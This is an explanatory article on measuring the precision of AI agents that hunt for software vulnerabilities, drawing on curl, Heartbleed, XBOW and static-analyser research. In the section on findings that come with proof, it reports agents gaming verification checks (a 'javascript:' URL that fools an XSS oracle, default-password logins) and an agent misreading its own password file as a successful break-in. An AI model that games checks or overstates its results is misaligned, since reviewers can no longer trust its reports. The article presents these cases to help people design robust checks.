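# Counting the vulnerabilities AI agents find: precision, base rates and the lessons of static-analyser and fuzzer evaluation

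## How static analysers, fuzzers and AI agents report vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a security guarantee, for example by reading data they have no right to or logging in as somebody else. Programmers have long used automatic tools to look for such flaws. A static analyser looks for defects in code without running it. A fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to a program and watches for crashes or other faults. In the past few years, programmers have also started using AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools, to search code for vulnerabilities.

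Companies that develop AI models now publish how many vulnerabilities their agents have found and what share proved real, and these figures serve as evidence that AI makes attackers and defenders more capable. Researchers who evaluate static analysers and fuzzers faced the same problems in measuring such results years earlier. The tools raised false alarms and reported the same flaw repeatedly, developers disputed whether reported flaws mattered, and test programs with known flaws turned out to bear little resemblance to real code. How far that experience applies to AI agents depends partly on what each kind of tool includes in its reports.

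### One missing check, three ways to find it

Heartbleed is a useful example because the flaw is tiny and so many tools missed it. It was in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt connections. A browser can check that a connection is still alive by sending the server a short message and stating its length, and the server sends the message back. OpenSSL copied the stated number of bytes without checking that the message was really that long. Anyone who sent one byte and claimed 65,535 got back that byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. Wheeler (2014) notes in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that the repair took a few lines.

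A static analyser can find this flaw by following data through the code without running it. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014) explains that data enters a program at a source, and that certain operations on data are called sinks. The analyser reports a defect when it can trace a path from a source to a dangerous sink with no adequate check on the way. Here the source is the network message, and the sink is `memcpy`, the function that copies a block of memory, called with the attacker's number as the amount to copy. The analyser's warning gives the file, the line, the kind of defect and often the path the data took. The warning is wrong if a check elsewhere in the program already limits the number.

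Coverity, the commercial analyser that Lippert was writing about, gave no warning for Heartbleed, even when its engineers reran it on the flawed OpenSSL with different settings. Synopsys' *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* attributes the miss to the source of the data, because nothing in the code made it obvious that the field holding the message came from outside. Coverity soon shipped a checker for such defects, and Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) describes another, which its author wrote as a plug-in for the Clang compiler's analyser. Both checkers appeared after Heartbleed was public, and Wheeler gives no credit for that sort of detection. He also discounts GrammaTech's analyser, which found Heartbleed after its makers switched on a slow analysis for the right stretch of code, because someone who already knows where the problem is does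 not need a tool. He credits only the free program CQual++ with finding Heartbleed unaided in an ordinary configuration, and for that he relies on an unnamed user at a government laboratory.

Fuzzers missed Heartbleed for a different reason. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuzzer as a loop that generates inputs, runs the program on them, checks each run and, in many designs, uses the results to choose the next inputs. It calls the check a bug oracle, a program that decides whether a run violated a particular security policy. The oracle in early fuzzers tested only for crashes. Reading past the end of a block of memory usually doesn't crash the program, which continues running with the wrong bytes.

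The remedy was a stricter oracle called AddressSanitizer, a detector that the compiler builds into a program to halt it when code accesses memory it should not. Wheeler reports that Christopher Celi, of the US standards institute NIST, tried it on a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. A normal message caused no error, but a malicious one crashed the server and produced an error trace containing "READ of size 65535". In 2015 Hanno Böck combined AddressSanitizer with a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware, though he thought the fuzzer as it was a year earlier would probably not have found it so easily. The compiler project LLVM now advises users of its own fuzzer to add such a detector in most cases.

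A fuzzer's evidence is an input that anyone can run again, together with the oracle's message. The sample message in The Fuzzing Project's *Beginner's Guide to Fuzzing* gives the type of error, the number of bytes involved, and the source file and line. This evidence leaves little room to dispute that a fault occurred, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could ever get that input to a real installation.

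An AI agent also runs in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes in the current state of the work, selects an action, carries it out and reasons over the result before choosing the next. Its actions can include running a static analyser or a fuzzer, so the boundary between agents and the older tools is blurred. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, divides the work and filters the output, is called the harness.

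In early 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found a missing check in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. The flaw was similar to the one in OpenSSL. The Hacker News (2026) lists it as a missing bounds check, meaning that the code did not test whether a value stayed within its permitted range. According to an account published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the agent first tried fuzzing Ghostscript and then reading its code, both without success. It then turned to the commit history, the record of past changes to the code, and found a change relevant to security. It looked for other places that called the same function but lacked the repair, and built a file that made Ghostscript crash. The finding came as a written argument with this file attached, so a reader could confirm the crash by opening the file, without relying on the argument.

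Many findings from agents come without a file that reproduces the bug. *ANT-2026-DD4RKCBA*, an entry in Anthropic's public record of its findings, concerns OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. It names a function, explains that a loop can write past the end of an array, and carries the label "not yet dynamically reproduced". This is closer to a static analyser's warning than to a fuzzer's crash, though it is better written than a typical warning. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, reported that models often hedge their findings with words like "possibly", and that the hedged findings vastly outnumber the solid ones. It found Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, clearly better in this respect, mainly because more of its findings came with a working demonstration. Cloudflare's own harness deliberately over-reports so that it misses fewer vulnerabilities.

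The written argument does have the large advantage that it can describe flaws for which fuzzers have no ready oracle. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an agent that examined Rocket.Chat, a chat application, and reported that one of its services accepted any password. The function that checked passwords returned a promise, a JavaScript object that represents a result not yet available. The login code tested the promise itself without waiting for the result, and JavaScript treats every promise as true. This flaw doesn't cause a crash or trigger a memory detector. GitHub's researchers confirmed it by setting up the affected version, writing the attack and logging in.

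GitHub also found that some of the agent's arguments were detailed and well evidenced but wrong. In one case the agent described a sound technique for breaking out of a sandbox, an enclosure meant to contain untrusted code, but other protections in the application blocked it. GitHub classed none of its false positives as hallucinations. The agent had cited real code but missed something else, much as a human auditor might. Such errors are hard to dismiss because the reviewer has to find what the agent missed.

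### Findings, bugs, vulnerabilities and CVEs

A finding is one unchecked report by a tool or agent that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for much the same thing. A bug is any defect, and a vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security guarantee. GitHub illustrates the difference with a command-line tool whose purpose is to run scripts that its user supplies. A flaw that lets the user slip in an extra command may be a bug, but the user gains nothing from it because they could already run any command. In GitHub's experience, a large proportion of the false alarms from automatic code scanners come from not considering what the software is for.

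A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVEs do not work well as an official count of findings, because one CVE can cover several findings and one finding can have several CVEs. Two teams independently found the Heartbleed vulnerability within a fortnight, Google's by reading source code and the Finnish company Codenomicon's with a fuzzing tool, but it has a single identifier, CVE-2014-0160. On the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its disclosures, one finding in the encryption library wolfSSL has two CVEs.

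Many real flaws never get a CVE identifier, since maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory. In February 2026 Joe Malcolm noted on a security mailing list that three flaws Anthropic had publicised, out of more than 500, appeared to have no CVEs, and that two did not appear in any released version. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about their significance. Schwartz (2026) took up the question on the same list in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*. A missing CVE is weak evidence against a finding, but a flaw that never reached a release has put few users at risk.

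### Four outcomes and three rates

To score a tool, evaluators sort each place in the code into one of four categories, according to whether the tool flagged it and whether it is vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable code | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the table:

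- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of existing vulnerabilities that the tool found.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless places that the tool wrongly flagged.

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 50 of them are vulnerable. A tool flags 40 places, 30 of which are vulnerable. Its precision is 75% (30/40), its recall is 60% (30/50), and its false positive rate is about 0.1% (10/9,950). Because vulnerable places are rare, a quarter of the tool's findings are wrong even though it flags only about one harmless place in a thousand.

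Published reports on AI agents confuse these terms. In statistics, "true positive rate" is a synonym for recall. Anthropic's dashboard defines it as the number of findings confirmed as valid divided by the number reviewed, which is precision, and gives it as 94.2% in November 2026. In the usual sense, that figure would mean Claude had found nearly every vulnerability in the code it searched, which nobody has measured. "False positive rate" is also used in an unusual sense. When Anthropic reports Cloudflare's opinion that Mythos Preview has a better false positive rate than human testers, the phrase almost certainly means the share of findings that proved wrong, or one minus precision. In the example above, that share is 25%, while the false positive rate in the statistical sense is 0.1%.

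Developers rarely publish a false positive rate in the strict sense, and with good reason. The rate requires a count of true negatives, and an open-ended search has no natural way to count them. For a single type of weakness, the count can make sense. The criteria that NIST uses for static analysers, which Wheeler adopts, define a site as a location where a given weakness might occur, so an evaluator can list, for example, every access to an array. An agent instructed to find anything wrong has no such list. To count the places where Rocket.Chat's login might have gone wrong, an evaluator could use lines, functions or possible sequences of requests, and the choice would determine the rate. For example, ten false alarms amount to 0.001% of a million lines but 0.1% of ten thousand functions.

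GitHub's harness nearly provides a list of true negatives. One stage suggested 1,003 possible issues across more than 40 code repositories, and a later stage audited each one and marked 139 as vulnerabilities. The other 864 look like negatives, but they can't be called true negatives yet because GitHub's researchers checked only issues that the audit had marked. Even if someone checked the rest, the list would include only issues that the model had suggested.

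Precision is the figure people publish because calculating it doesn't require counting true negatives, but it does require a definition of "real". GitHub describes its method as having a "high true positive rate". Merging repeats reduced its 139 marked issues to 91. The researchers could not reproduce 20 of these, rejected 52 more as low in severity and kept 19 as worth reporting. Precision is 78% if "real" means that a person could reproduce the problem, and 21% if it means serious enough to report.

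### The claim at issue

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, reported a much larger number. The company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Such a count cannot by itself measure uplift, the increase in what someone can do with an AI system over what they could do without it, although readers tend to take it that way. It supplies at most one of the two quantities needed for the comparison. The update also reports that several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but it does not explain how they measured either rate.

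Anthropic withheld the details of partners' findings because attackers could use them before users had installed the fixes. This is standard practice in the industry, and sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence to test the total of ten thousand. Anyone who wants to rely on that total, or one like it, needs to know whether each finding is real and by whose definition, whether several findings describe the same flaw, and how many matter for security. If people checked only some of the findings, it also matters whether those resemble the rest. The remaining questions are how many vulnerabilities the search missed and what the same people would have found in the same month without the model.

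## Base rates: why precision depends on the code being searched

Anthropic's 94.2% figure covers findings from many open-source projects. The same agent could have much lower precision on any one of them without making more mistakes per function, because precision depends on how many vulnerabilities the code contains as well as on the tool.

### From error rates to precision

If a program has 100,000 functions and 100 of them are vulnerable, a tool with 90% recall will flag 90 of the vulnerable ones. If its false positive rate is only 1%, it will also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless functions. Its precision is then 90/1,089, or 8.3%.

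This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that something is present once a test for it has come back positive. Write b for the base rate (the share of examined code locations that are in fact vulnerable), r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The tool rightly flags a share rb of all functions and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b), so:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

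When b is small, f applies to almost the whole program and r to only a small part of it, so better recall raises precision very little. If the tool in the example found all 100 vulnerabilities, its precision would rise only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. To reach 94.2% precision on this program with its original recall, the tool would have to raise no more than five or six false alarms, a false positive rate of about 1 in 18,000.

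Counting lines instead of functions would change the rates but not the precision. If every function had ten lines and each vulnerability were on a single line, the 999 false alarms would be 0.1% of the harmless lines. The base rate would also fall to a tenth, and the tool would still report 90 real vulnerabilities among 1,089 findings. An agent's search has no natural unit, but the argument still holds as long as false alarms grow with the amount of harmless code.

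The effect of moving a tool from one program to another is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of real findings for each false one:

TP / FP = b / (1 − b) × r / f

Here b / (1 − b) depends only on the code. The likelihood ratio, r / f, measures how many times more likely the tool is to flag a vulnerable function than a harmless one. In the example, b / (1 − b) is 1/999 and r / f is 90, so their product gives 90 real findings for every 999 false ones.

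A precision of 94.2% means the odds that a reported vulnerability is real are about 16.2 to 1. If the tool stays the same and vulnerabilities become ten times rarer, the odds drop to 1.62 to 1 and precision falls to about 62%. If they become ten times rarer again, precision falls to 14%.

It is generous to assume that a tool performs equally well on well-audited code. The vulnerabilities left there are the ones that earlier reviewers and tools missed, so recall probably falls along with the base rate. The false positive rate also depends on the code. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that AI tools raise far more false alarms in C and C++ than in languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors, even though C and C++ programs have more such errors to find.

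In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) made this argument about intrusion detection, the automatic search for signs of attack in computer or network activity. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the factor that limits such a system, and that an acceptable rate may be impossible to achieve in some cases. He illustrated the point with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

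Twenty-five years later, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt presented the same puzzle, with the same numbers, at the Black Hat security conference. He builds agents that attack web applications for the company XBOW. In his slides, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, he argued that because vulnerabilities are rare, asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real produces many false alarms.

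### One heavily audited program

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and billions of other devices. It has about 176,000 lines of C code, which its developers have fuzzed and analysed for years. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI also led to between two and three hundred fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. If base rates matter, the next agent to search curl ought to have a low precision.

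That next agent ran on Claude Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received its report on 6 May 2026. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", meaning that the model had checked each candidate against the source code a second time. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that his security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one as a vulnerability, at low severity. Three of the others concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the team judged the last to be an ordinary bug.

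Five findings are too few to estimate precision reliably. A tool whose true precision was 50% would do this badly nearly one time in five. The curl code also contained more vulnerabilities than the scan suggested. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. The project counts only flaws in released code, and the previous release had come out a week before the Mythos report, so nearly all of the 18 must have been there for the model to find. That is about one known vulnerability for every 10,000 lines, and the real number was certainly higher. The scan's poor results were therefore partly due to low recall as well as to the rarity of vulnerabilities.

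A larger test came on 5 November, when curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects that sign up for it. Anthropic graded one as medium severity and 44 as low. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports. curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine were still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and has been openly sceptical of Anthropic's project.

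Stenberg gave the full results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not even bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck had counted six vulnerabilities, so either the maintainers changed their minds about one report or VulnCheck included one from someone else.

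In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), Stenberg sorted every report that curl had received since April 2019, when it began paying for vulnerabilities.

| Reports to curl | Total | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reporters, April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

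(One of the 477 was still under assessment.)

The odds form gives a rough check on whether rarity alone could explain the scanner's result. Five real findings and 40 false ones give odds of 0.125 to 1, against 16.2 to 1 for Anthropic's pooled figure. With an unchanged tool, vulnerabilities would have to be about 130 times rarer in curl than in the projects behind that figure. That is hard to believe, because curl was on course to publish 30 CVEs in the first half of 2026.

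### Bug or vulnerability

curl's strict definition of a vulnerability better explains most of the gap. Its disclosure policy lists problems that the team usually doesn't treat as security issues. These include small memory leaks, crashes that a malicious server can cause but that lead to nothing worse, and faults that appear only when an application uses the library in a way the documentation rules out. Another project might well accept some of these as vulnerabilities.

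The verdicts fit this explanation. The curl maintainers found a real defect in 41 of the scanner's 45 reports, or 91%, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%. They would have found far fewer if the scanner had mostly mistaken sound code for faulty code. Of the 40 findings they rejected as vulnerabilities, 36 were bugs that they did not consider security issues.

The base rate still matters, because a stricter definition of a vulnerability leaves fewer to find. It also makes every ordinary bug a potential false alarm, and a tool is much more likely to flag those bugs than sound code. A program that has had less attention than curl probably has a higher ratio of serious flaws to trivial ones, so the same agent would probably be more precise there, even under curl's policy. Anthropic's pooled figure can't show how much more precise. To measure that, one team would have to judge findings from both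 kinds of program by the same rules.

The scanner also did worse than other reporters judged by the same team. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its vulnerability reports, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg thinks the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it was "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Some of the difference arose because curl had begun raising its requirements for counting a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability. In October, Stenberg said he planned to decline more reports about flaws that hurt no users, because he had seen too many that depended on sequences of options nobody was likely to use. Maintainers who say they are drowning in reports have a motive to reject them, but curl publishes these reports and its verdicts, and invites anyone who disagrees to argue the case.

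Over the longer run, the share of reports to curl that prove to be vulnerabilities has changed little. It was 15% in the years to October 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put it at 15 to 16% in April 2026, after a bad spell in which people flooded the project with reports that language models had made up. Reports were by then arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and by late May at four to five times the 2024 rate. Precision alone therefore doesn't show that the number of real vulnerabilities rose from about one a month to about five.

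The kind of report that failed did change. Since the spring, invented flaws have almost disappeared, and real but minor bugs have taken their place. When a reader asked about the improvement, Stenberg, writing online as bagder, credited changes in the tools and said curl had changed nothing. The tools can't be the full explanation, because curl had stopped paying for reports on 1 February, and Stenberg had earlier blamed the promise of money for attracting people who sent in worthless reports in the hope of being paid.

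In September Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, a flaw in which curl continues to use a piece of memory after giving it up. In rare conditions a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine. curl graded the flaw high, a level it had given to only two vulnerabilities since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The scanner can therefore be useful to curl even with the 11% precision measured on one batch of 45 reports, though at that rate somebody at curl has to read about nine reports for each vulnerability confirmed.

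### Findings that come with proof

Base rates still matter when an agent can run code to demonstrate each vulnerability before reporting it. Dolan-Gavitt found that permission to run commands was not enough to prevent false reports. One of his agents made a mistake with quotation marks, printed its own machine's password file and took this as evidence that it had broken into the target.

His remedy was to have an ordinary program, with no AI in it, make the decision instead of the model. The agent supplies evidence of a particular kind, and the program checks it. The most reliable evidence is a planted secret, also known as a canary or flag. Before the search starts, the testers put a long random string somewhere that no attacker should be able to reach. If the agent returns the string, it has got in, because it could not have guessed the string.

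The hiding place depends on the flaw. To test whether an attacker can read arbitrary files or run commands, XBOW puts the secret in a file outside the folder that the web server publishes. For SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, the secret goes into the database. For server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into fetching pages, it goes on a second server that only the target can reach. One of XBOW's agents found such a flaw in the data system Apache Druid by retrieving the secret. People can also plant secrets by hand, for instance in another user's private profile. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access rules of the project-management program Redmine.

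Some checks don't require planting anything. If an agent claims to have found an SQL injection, the checking program can require the agent to supply two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The program then sends both and times the replies.

Bayes' rule still applies to checked findings, but the false positive rate becomes tiny. Suppose a check confirms 80% of real findings and lets through one in every 1,000 false findings. Added to the tool in the worked example, it would leave 72 real findings and about one false one, for a precision of almost 99%. Recall would fall from 90% to 72%. Dolan-Gavitt describes the same trade-off for file-reading flaws. A check that accepts any request that returns the server's password file lets through more false findings, while one that demands a script that can fetch any file by name rejects more real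 flaws.

The calculation assumes that the check has a fixed error rate, but an agent can raise that rate by looking for weaknesses in the check. XBOW's check for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in somebody else's browser, opened the web address the agent supplied and waited for a dialog box to appear. An agent submitted an address beginning with `javascript:`, which tells the browser to run a script directly, so the dialog box appeared without any involvement from the website under test. Dolan-Gavitt showed two more cheats of this kind. Checks that use random secrets resist them fairly well, because the agent would have to predict the string.

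For programs in C and C++, memory-error detectors such as AddressSanitizer do a similar job and can catch faults such as CVE-2026-92392. They miss logic flaws that cause no memory error, such as CVE-2026-8924, another curl vulnerability from 2026. If the hostname in a web address ended in a dot, a website could get past the check that prevents it from setting a cookie for a whole domain such as co.uk, and curl would then send that cookie to other sites in the domain.

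Planted secrets can miss flaws too. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that hand-planted secrets work for flaws that reveal confidential information, so a flaw that only lets an attacker alter or delete data would not reveal the secret. He also names two classes of flaw that are hard to check automatically. One is the misuse of identifiers, where a user changes a number in a request and receives someone else's records. The other is errors in business logic, the rules about who may do what. To check for either, a program would have to know which actions the application's owner intends to allow.

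An agent can pass the check without finding a vulnerability if it uses the software as intended. Many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file, so an agent can fetch the secret from one that way. When testers forgot to change default passwords, agents "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator. Dolan-Gavitt promises zero false positives in the title of the talk, but concedes in the talk itself that intended behaviour remains an exception.

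curl's experience shows how large that exception can be. Anthropic's scanner supplied reproducers, meaning files or scripts that trigger the fault, with its 45 findings. They seem to have worked well as proof that something was wrong, given that only four reports described no bug at all. They could not settle whether the bug was a vulnerability, which was where 36 of the 45 failed. An agent that runs code can largely escape the false alarms that come from misreading a program, but it remains exposed to those that come from misjudging what matters.

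### Asking a second model

Many findings have no suitable oracle, and having people check them is expensive. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security about a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them came to $128,000 in labour. At the same pace, checking the findings in the worked example would take about six hours for every real vulnerability. Developers therefore often have another model, or the same model in a fresh session, read each finding and discard those it classifies as false.

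In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested AI agents as a filter for static-analyser warnings. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, each labelled vulnerable or harmless. Four static analysers between them flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. Xiong and Zhang then asked three agents, running on three different models, whether each warning was real. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the share of harmless programs still flagged to 6.3%.

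They then ran that combination on the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 of those, or 22%. In the worked example, a filter with these error rates would keep about 70 of the 90 real findings and 64 of the 999 false ones. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 52%, but the filter would discard 20 real vulnerabilities. On the benchmark, where more than half of the programs are vulnerable by design, the same filter has a precision of about 93%.

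The losses varied widely by type of vulnerability. The agent dismissed about 1% of the SQL injections and 2% of the flaws that let an attacker run system commands, since in both it could follow the attacker's data through the code. It dismissed 77% of the weak encryption cases and 85% of the weak hashing cases, in which a program scrambles data with a method that attackers can defeat.

Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes treated these as breaches of good practice rather than exploitable flaws, and sometimes assumed protections that did not exist. Assuming nonexistent protections is plainly an error. But dismissing a weak hash as bad practice is closer to what curl's maintainers do, and a reader as strict as they are would count fewer than 314 mistakes. A developer who filters findings this way is letting the model decide what counts as a vulnerability in each class.

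On newer code, the same agent did much better. Xiong and Zhang drew 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects whose flaws became known after the model's training data ended. Two human raters judged 22 of the warnings false and 28 true. The agent recognised 21 of the false warnings and wrongly dismissed only one of the true ones. Part of this success came from easy cases, however. At least 12 of the false warnings concerned variables that the analyser had reported as unused, which the agent could refute by finding a place where the program used them.

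Results were worse on real Java projects. In a sample of 50 warnings, the agent OpenHands running on GPT-5 recognised 93% of the false ones, the highest share in the comparison, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real ones. With DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 39% of the false warnings. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer errors, but their error rates still need to be measured on code similar to the code being searched.

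A model that scores well on a benchmark can do poorly on real code. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as filters for warnings and rated them by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on the OWASP Benchmark, close to the top. On warnings from seven real open-source projects, it scored only 0.372, while GPT-5 led with 0.955.

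The audit stage in GitHub's harness is a filter of this kind, and the 78% precision applies only to the findings that passed it. To estimate how many of the 864 issues it dropped were real vulnerabilities, GitHub's researchers would have to check a random sample of them by hand.

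## What counts as a confirmed vulnerability

Anthropic's scanner had a precision of 91% on curl if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do, and both figures are valid. Almost twenty years earlier, people evaluating static analysers had the same difficulty deciding what to count.

### Wrong, trivial and serious warnings

FindBugs is a free static analyser that looks for suspicious patterns in Java programs. In 2007 Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, a group of FindBugs developers and Google engineers, complained in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* about an earlier comparison of bug-finding tools. That comparison had counted a warning as false unless a developer believed the defect could make the application misbehave significantly. It did not make this definition clear, and the group confirmed it only through personal communication.

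Under that definition, a tool can be right about the code and its warning can still count as a false positive. In Sun's Java libraries, a programmer tried to catch unprintable characters by testing whether a byte was below 32 or above 128. The second test can never succeed, because Java stores bytes as numbers from −128 to 127. FindBugs correctly flagged it, but the characters the programmer had in mind are stored as negative numbers, so the first test catches them and the program works. In other cases, programmers had written an error on purpose, as a quick way to make the program stop.

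Ayewah and colleagues classified 379 FindBugs warnings about Java 6 by hand. Their categories give three precision figures for the same tool on the same code.

| A warning is real if | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs analysed the code correctly | 374 | 99% |
| the defect seems to affect what the program does | 214 | 56% |
| the code clearly does something far from its purpose | 38 | 10% |

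The reviewers were judging a tool that some of them had built, and they conceded that other reviewers would draw the lines slightly differently. A badly broken method might also be harmless because nothing calls it.

They thought the problem was worse in Java than in C. A C program can overwrite its own memory, and they considered every feasible buffer overflow harmful. But a C project can decline to treat a fault as a security problem, as curl does with some crashes.

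### Warnings that developers ignore

Google later adopted a definition based on what developers do, which Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. An effective false positive is a warning after which developers took no positive action. A correct warning that nobody understands, and that developers so ignore, is therefore an effective false positive, while a mistaken warning is not if developers change the code anyway to make it easier to read.

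One Google check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a function for formatting text. About once a week, a developer wrongly complained that the check was mistaken. These developers had used placeholders other than `%s`, the only one the function accepted. Sadowski and colleagues report that the complaints stopped after the team reworded the warning to explain this. The tool's effective precision therefore improved with no change to its analysis.

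Google's limit on effective false positives depends on when a check runs. A compiler check must produce none, because a false alarm there would stop an engineer from building correct code. A code review check may have a rate of up to 10%, since engineers expect to weigh review comments before acting on them. The first author chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to keep developers satisfied and matched the cutoffs at other companies. In 2011 Google stopped showing FindBugs warnings in code review, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

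Google enforces the limit by disabling an analyser when the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%. In January 2018 developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5%. The ratio leaves out warnings that developers ignored without clicking either button, so the true share of effective false positives was probably higher.

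The 10% limit would be hard to apply to AI agents. A developer can judge most FindBugs warnings from a few lines of code, while curl's security team spent hours on five findings from Mythos Preview. Agents also mostly search code that is already in use, which developers are less willing to change. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of issues real problems when the compiler flagged them, but only 21% when the same kinds of issue were found in code already in the company's repository. Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings during a week set aside for the task in 2009, filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%.

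Effective false positives are a good measure of how much of a developer's time a tool wastes, but a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can exploit a flaw that its developers ignored.

### Six kinds of confirmation

An AI agent's finding can go through several checks before anyone calls it confirmed, usually from the quickest to the slowest.

| Confirmation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
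|---|---|---|
| The model checks its own finding | The argument survived a second reading | Whether the model made the same mistake twice |
| A program reproduces the fault | The fault occurs under the test conditions | Whether an attacker could create those conditions |
| An outside security firm agrees | Specialists consider the flaw real | Whether it breaks a guarantee that the project makes |
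| The maintainer agrees | The person responsible accepts it as a vulnerability | Whether another project would have accepted it |
| The maintainer releases a fix | Somebody thought the code worth changing | Whether security was the reason |
| Somebody publishes an advisory | Users have a public warning | Whether the maintainer agreed, and how serious the flaw is |

The word "confirmed" can refer to any of these. In Mythos Preview's report on curl it meant only the first.

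Reproduction is much stronger evidence, but it depends on the conditions of the test. For *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reran MemLock, a fuzzer that searches for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. When MemLock's developers tested it on a program called flex, they lowered the limit on the stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of its function calls, and did not mention this in their paper. MemLock found the crashes it was credited with only under the lowered limit, so anyone using that limit could reproduce crashes that no ordinary user would encounter.

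Anthropic uses six outside firms to reproduce each finding, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. Anthropic warns that a firm may get a verdict wrong in either direction, and describes the count of true positives as only one proxy for impact. That count includes flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had "acknowledged" 3,635 of the 5,087 findings sent to them. Anthropic defines this as a response to the report, so a reply rejecting the finding counts. The dashboard does not show how many findings maintainers accepted.

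Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable proxy than its firms' verdicts, although a slow one. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%, by the same date. That share should not be treated as precision, because many of the other reports were still pending.

Counting fixes can also overstate the number of real flaws, because developers sometimes change code in response to a mistaken warning. At Google, developers often acted on a FindBugs warning about a possibly missing value even when the value could never be missing, because a small edit seemed safer than leaving contradictory code in place. A fix may also be unrelated to the agent's report. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted several flaws that maintainers appeared to have repaired before Anthropic reported them. One was in Temporal, a system that runs business processes,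 whose developers released a fix on 15 April 2026, while Anthropic's record dates the report to 8 May. An earlier fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, since somebody else may have found it independently, but the agent's report probably didn't lead to the repair.

### CVEs as evidence

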